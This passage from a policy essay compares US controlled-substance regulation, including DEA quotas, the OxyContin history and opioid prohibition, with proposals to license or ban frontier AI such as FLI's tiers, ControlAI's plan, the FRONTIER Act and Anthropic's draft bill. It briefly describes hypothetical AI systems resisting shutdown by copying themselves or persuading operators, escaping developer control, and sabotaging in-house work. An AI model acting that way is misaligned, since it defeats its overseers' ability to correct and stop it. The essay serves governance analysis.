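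DEA can reasonably argue that the total quota was high enough. In 2023, it and FDA said that manufacturers of amphetamine medicines had sold only about 70% of what their quotas allowed in 2022. Economists at Brookings answered this kind of argument in July 2026 comments to DEA, writing that complex rules and late allocations leave manufacturers unable to use the quota they receive. Both claims can be true, because a national total may be adequate while the company with spare capacity lacks permission to use it.

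PolicyRisk's *DEA Proposes Changes to Drug Quota Applications* reports that on November 10, 2026, DEA raised its 2026 quotas for hydromorphone and three stimulants, effective immediately. Manufacturers had seven weeks left in the year to use the increase.

Quotas are harder to defend because they prevent little diversion. Most diversion happens later, when doctors prescribe drugs, pharmacies dispense them and patients use them. Wosinska wants Congress to change the quota law as well as the agency that runs it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Future of Life Institute's cap on how fast a system may run. If hospitals depended on a model close to the cap and demand surged, its provider would have to turn some of them away or wait for governments to agree on a higher limit.

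### OxyContin and the pharma problem

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a brand of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. Each tablet released the drug over about 12 hours, so it could hold much more oxycodone than an ordinary painkiller. Users soon found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once.

Oxycodone was in Schedule II, the strictest schedule for a medicine, and few people dispute that it belonged there. OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, was therefore subject to quotas, secure storage and a ban on refills. Its annual sales still grew from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000.

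Purdue did this largely by persuading doctors, whom Congress had trusted to decide who got the drug. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about OxyContin's risk of addiction and abuse. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to further federal crimes and admitted giving the DEA misleading information to obtain larger quotas. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA had raised the national quota for oxycodone by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013. The quota was supposed to match medical need, but the DEA estimated need partly from prescriptions that the industry had encouraged.

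Any company wants to sell more, but the maker of an addictive drug has an unusually strong incentive to manipulate its market and its regulators. Lawrence and Pozen call this the pharma problem. They would keep legal access to such drugs but restrict manufacturers' lobbying and advertising.

A license for a top-tier AI system could fail in the same way. The developer would profit from wide use, so it would have reason to persuade customers to give an agent more permissions and less supervision. Customers, like the doctors, would depend on the developer for much of what they knew about the risks. A safety plan approved before training would not prevent this. The law would also have to cover what developers tell customers, and someone other than the developer would have to monitor how the system behaves in use.

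### The prohibition problem

When officials restricted the supply of prescription opioids, many people who were addicted turned to illegal ones. Lawrence and Pozen use this history to illustrate the prohibition problem, which is that bans tend to backfire when demand hardly responds to price or punishment. By the late 2000s, opioid overdoses were killing more than 20,000 Americans a year. As doctors and police cut off the pills, dealers supplied heroin, and by 2017 annual deaths had risen to nearly 50,000. When police then focused on heroin, dealers switched to fentanyl, which is easier to smuggle because it is far more potent, and opioid overdoses killed almost 80,000 people in 2023.

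Enforcement may not have caused all of these deaths. Poverty, isolation and trauma also drove the crisis, and traffickers might have adopted fentanyl anyway because it is cheap to make. But smugglers facing tougher enforcement generally prefer drugs that pack more doses into a smaller parcel. Punishment also does harm, and in the late 2010s US police made more than 1.5 million drug arrests a year.

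Prohibition can succeed under the right conditions. Lawrence and Pozen credit the DEA with shutting down the market for methaqualone (Quaalude) soon after it became popular in nightclubs in the 1970s. Relatively few people had come to depend on it, and safer sedatives such as Valium were fairly easy to get.

By those two conditions, a ban on superintelligence has a much better chance than a ban on today's agents. Nobody yet relies on superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute argues that narrower tools can supply nearly all of its benefits. Coding agents already have many paying customers, and a company that stopped using them would fall behind competitors that didn't. This pressure could make demand for AI almost as stubborn as addiction. A compute cap would also encourage developers to get more ability out of less computation, much as drug enforcement encourages traffickers to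 sell more potent drugs, and the resulting models would be easier to hide.

### Four gates for AI

A government could require approval at several points in the life of an AI system. Registration is the mildest requirement because the authority mainly learns who is building what. The Future of Life Institute would require registration before a developer trains a Tier 2 system. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, also proposes a license for any data center that operates above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The data center's owner would have to track its chips and verify its customers' identities.

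By the rough conversion Aguirre uses, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is about 100 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at full speed, a site that small would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount at which ControlAI would require a training license. The low limit makes it harder to spread a large training run over many unlicensed sites, but it would also apply to universities and firms that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Registration would have to be as simple for them as it is for doctors.

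Approval before training is much more demanding. Under ControlAI's proposal, applicants would present detailed plans for reducing risk, including a shutdown procedure. With no model to test, the authority could judge only what the developer intends to do. The FDA faces a similar difficulty before a drug's first human trial and relies on animal studies. Tests on smaller models could serve the same purpose for AI, though a larger model may develop abilities that the smaller ones lacked. The advantage of approval at this stage is that it comes before anyone can steal the weights or use the system inside the company.

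Requiring approval before an AI system is released resembles the FDA's review of new medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that this model works for drugs because the FDA's power to require tests and its power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A company tests more thoroughly because it needs approval, and it has reason to deal honestly with the FDA because it will need approval for its next drug too.

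Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make this possible:

- The regulator can identify the product and the companies that make it.
- Tests can measure the main risks.
- The regulator can observe when companies develop and test a product.
- The industry has few enough companies to supervise.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they do so at large sites. But the product changes with every update and every new tool, and many parties build and use it. Evaluators also have nothing like the records FDA uses to estimate how often a type of drug damages the liver. Carpenter and Ezell wrote before the tests of 2026, which measure some failures of control quite well, but their point about unknown harms still holds.

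Restrictions that apply only at release also do not cover in-house use, where Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to appear first. They are most useful for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

The strictest restriction is an outright ban. The Future of Life Institute's version is based on compute and is easy to state. ControlAI would also ban any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and any AI that improves or develops other AI systems. The second ban would outlaw work that Anthropic's researchers were already doing with an unreleased model in August. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban based on intelligence avoids the weaknesses of a compute count, but someone has to decide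 when a system exceeds the limit, preferably before a developer finishes building it.

### Can a developer prove that a system will not resist shutdown?

The Future of Life Institute's Tier 3 allows release in principle, but only after a formal proof that the system is controllable. Someone must first write the requirement as a precise mathematical statement, called a specification, and then describe the system and whatever it interacts with in equally precise terms. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the described system satisfies the specification, and software checks every line.

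AI has made the last step far easier. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of major theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Engineers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core completed in 2009. AI could probably do comparable work much faster now.

A correct proof does not reveal mistakes in the first two steps. The proof of seL4 assumes the processor matches its description. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a flaw in many processors that lets one program infer another's secrets from small timing differences. The proof did not cover such leaks, so seL4 could satisfy its specification on an insecure computer.

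An engineer could prove that pressing a button will cut an AI system's power whatever the model is computing. This would be useful, but it would not prove that the system meets a duty never to resist being turned off. The system could already have copied itself elsewhere or persuaded its operator not to press the button. Ruling out copying would require an accurate description of every computer the system could reach, including security flaws that nobody has found, and ruling out persuasion would require a mathematical account of how people respond to what they read. Proving a conjecture in pure mathematics requires neither, because the conjecture makes no claim about the world.

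In a 2024 paper cited by the Future of Life Institute, Dalrymple and colleagues propose addressing this problem by combining a mathematical model of the world with a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. This could work where the relevant part of the world is small. In 2017, for example, researchers proved several properties of an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. Its neural networks had only 300 neurons each and took in five numbers, such as distance and speed. The billing-software agent takes in arbitrary text and code and can run commands, so "safe" has no comparably simple description.

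The institute expects verifiable code written by AI to replace neural networks. This would make the system itself much easier to analyze, but people would still have to specify what it may do in the world. A sealed tool with a narrow job might pass. Nobody currently knows how to write the full specification for a general agent connected to the internet, let alone prove that the agent meets it.

Tier 3 would therefore ban most of the agents it covers, even though it looks like a licensing rule. The institute does not call Tier 3 a ban, but it largely accepts this result in its answers to critics. It argues that companies should have to "guarantee their products are safe before releasing them", that nobody knows how to control AGI, and that governments have successfully banned other profitable technologies, such as human cloning and biological weapons.

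That position is coherent for systems that could permanently escape control, but less persuasive for agents that businesses already use and whose mistakes people can usually find and reverse. A legislature that wants a ban should say so in the law, instead of making approval seem possible while requiring a proof no one can provide. Aguirre's alternative, a safety case based on evidence, at least gives developers a requirement they could try to meet.

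### Three plans for the United States

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on July 23, 2026. It went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately on Capitol Hill. The table compares both with ControlAI's plan, which is not a bill.

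| | ControlAI's plan | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Developers training above 10²⁵ FLOP, large computing sites, and anyone building an application on a licensed model | Outside evaluators | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves |
| How the government stops a model | It refuses a license or orders a shutdown | It uses an emergency power | It asks a federal court for an order |
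| Who can tighten the rules | An expert board within the regulator | The Commerce Department, within limits | Congress |

ControlAI's proposal comes closest to drug scheduling because it would require permission to train a large model. The regulator would be an independent commission, split almost evenly between the political parties and funded by fees from the companies it licenses. It would automatically approve new applications that are "substantially similar" to licensed ones and no more capable. That would reduce delay, but prosecutors and chemists have argued over the phrase "substantially similar" in drug law since 1986.

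The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on outside inspection. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents, and larger companies would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face the strictest duties. Under the act, evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department would assess these companies. An evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and could lose its license if its methods became obsolete.

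Those evaluators apply a different standard from the CSA and the Future of Life Institute. They pass a model if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing both by size and probability. Evading the control of a developer or user is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, but only if the harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that would fail a less useful one, whereas usefulness does not affect the institute's count.

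The bill also has a flaw that drug officials would recognize. It would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better training methods allowed dangerous models to be trained with less compute than the threshold, officials would have to ask Congress to lower it.

Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to act. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, above the same $1 billion or 50-person limits, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but developers could pay them as long as the payment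 did not depend on the result.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism. The court would weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also cites lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which would repeat the pharma problem among the inspectors. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

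Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. The Defense Department labeled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, and an official who could block models without a judge could use that power against a company for political reasons. But a court could review a short-term emergency order after it took effect, which would protect developers without leaving a dangerous model available during the case. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, so it would be hard for states to make up for a weak federal power. Anthropic has said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it.

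A third effort was under way in the Senate, where Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were close to introducing a bill in early September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

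### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Drug law has already settled part of the constitutional question. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of making a stimulant called Euphoria, which DEA had put in Schedule I by temporary order. They argued that only Congress could decide what counts as a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. It held that Congress may delegate this power if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and that the CSA did so by requiring an imminent hazard to public safety, consideration of specific factors, notice and an expiry date. The Court added that a defendant can challenge a temporary order at trial, although nobody can challenge it directly when DEA issues it.

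An AI law with similar limits would probably survive a court challenge, even if it let an agency put a newly dangerous model in the top tier at once. But the law would have to grant that power explicitly. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress must pass new legislation, because courts now expect clear authorization for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. They also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

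*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes the wording of that legislation more important. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. If Congress wrote "controllable" into a statute without defining it, as it did with "accepted medical use", a court could reject the agency's definition after developers had spent years complying with it. Congress can avoid this by expressly giving the agency authority to define the term, as the FRONTIER Act does for the "substantial modification" of a model.

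*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of laws, and judges still usually defer to agencies on technical facts. Anthropic's draft would instead have the court decide every question about a model "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Judges with no training in AI would have to settle disputes over test awareness that UK AISI and Anthropic have not settled.

### Weights, algorithms and free speech

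The DEA can restrict a drug without restricting what anyone says about it. In 2002, a federal appeals court upheld an order that the agency stop threatening the licenses of doctors who recommended marijuana to patients. The line between a product and speech is less clear for AI, because a model and the research behind it both consist of information.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein needed a government license to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. The courts treated code as a form of expression when programmers read it, but did not extend this to code that only instructs a machine. Weights are more like the second kind, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. The case is not binding, and a developer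 could answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study them.

Even if courts protected weights as speech, Mark and Scher expect that a licensing system for releases would survive if it included adequate procedural safeguards. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm, a test that governments rarely meet. The government could therefore probably block the release of a dangerous model, but not the publication of a paper explaining how to train one.

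### Copying a model and training a new one

The prohibition problem is worst where production is small and hidden. A few people can make fentanyl in a rented building with ordinary equipment. Frontier training needs far more hardware and power. By Aguirre's conversion, 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, enough for more than 50,000 American homes. One company in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, produce nearly all of them. Inspectors could find a training site this large and check what it was doing far more easily than police can find a drug laboratory.

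Some developers would still evade a ban. US prosecutors have charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, developers can spread a training run across several sites, and better methods will let them train a given model at a smaller site. Governments can cheat too. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret program for years, which weakens the Future of Life Institute's claim that such bans have succeeded. But a large data center is harder to hide than a biological weapons program, because its power supply reveals it, whereas biological weapons can be made in buildings that look like vaccine plants. A ban on training runs far larger than today's largest would therefore be easier to enforce than most drug laws, at least for some years and among countries that accept inspection.

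Once a model exists, restricting it is harder than restricting any drug, because anyone with the weights can copy them without using them up, while a dealer has to buy or make every gram he sells. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Vaults and inventories protect drugs partly because a theft leaves stock missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Security rules for top-tier models would therefore need to be much stricter than those for Schedule I drugs, and to keep a model restricted, a government would have to act before anyone published or stole it. After that, controls on chips could limit how many copies people run at once, but they could not stop a small group from running one.
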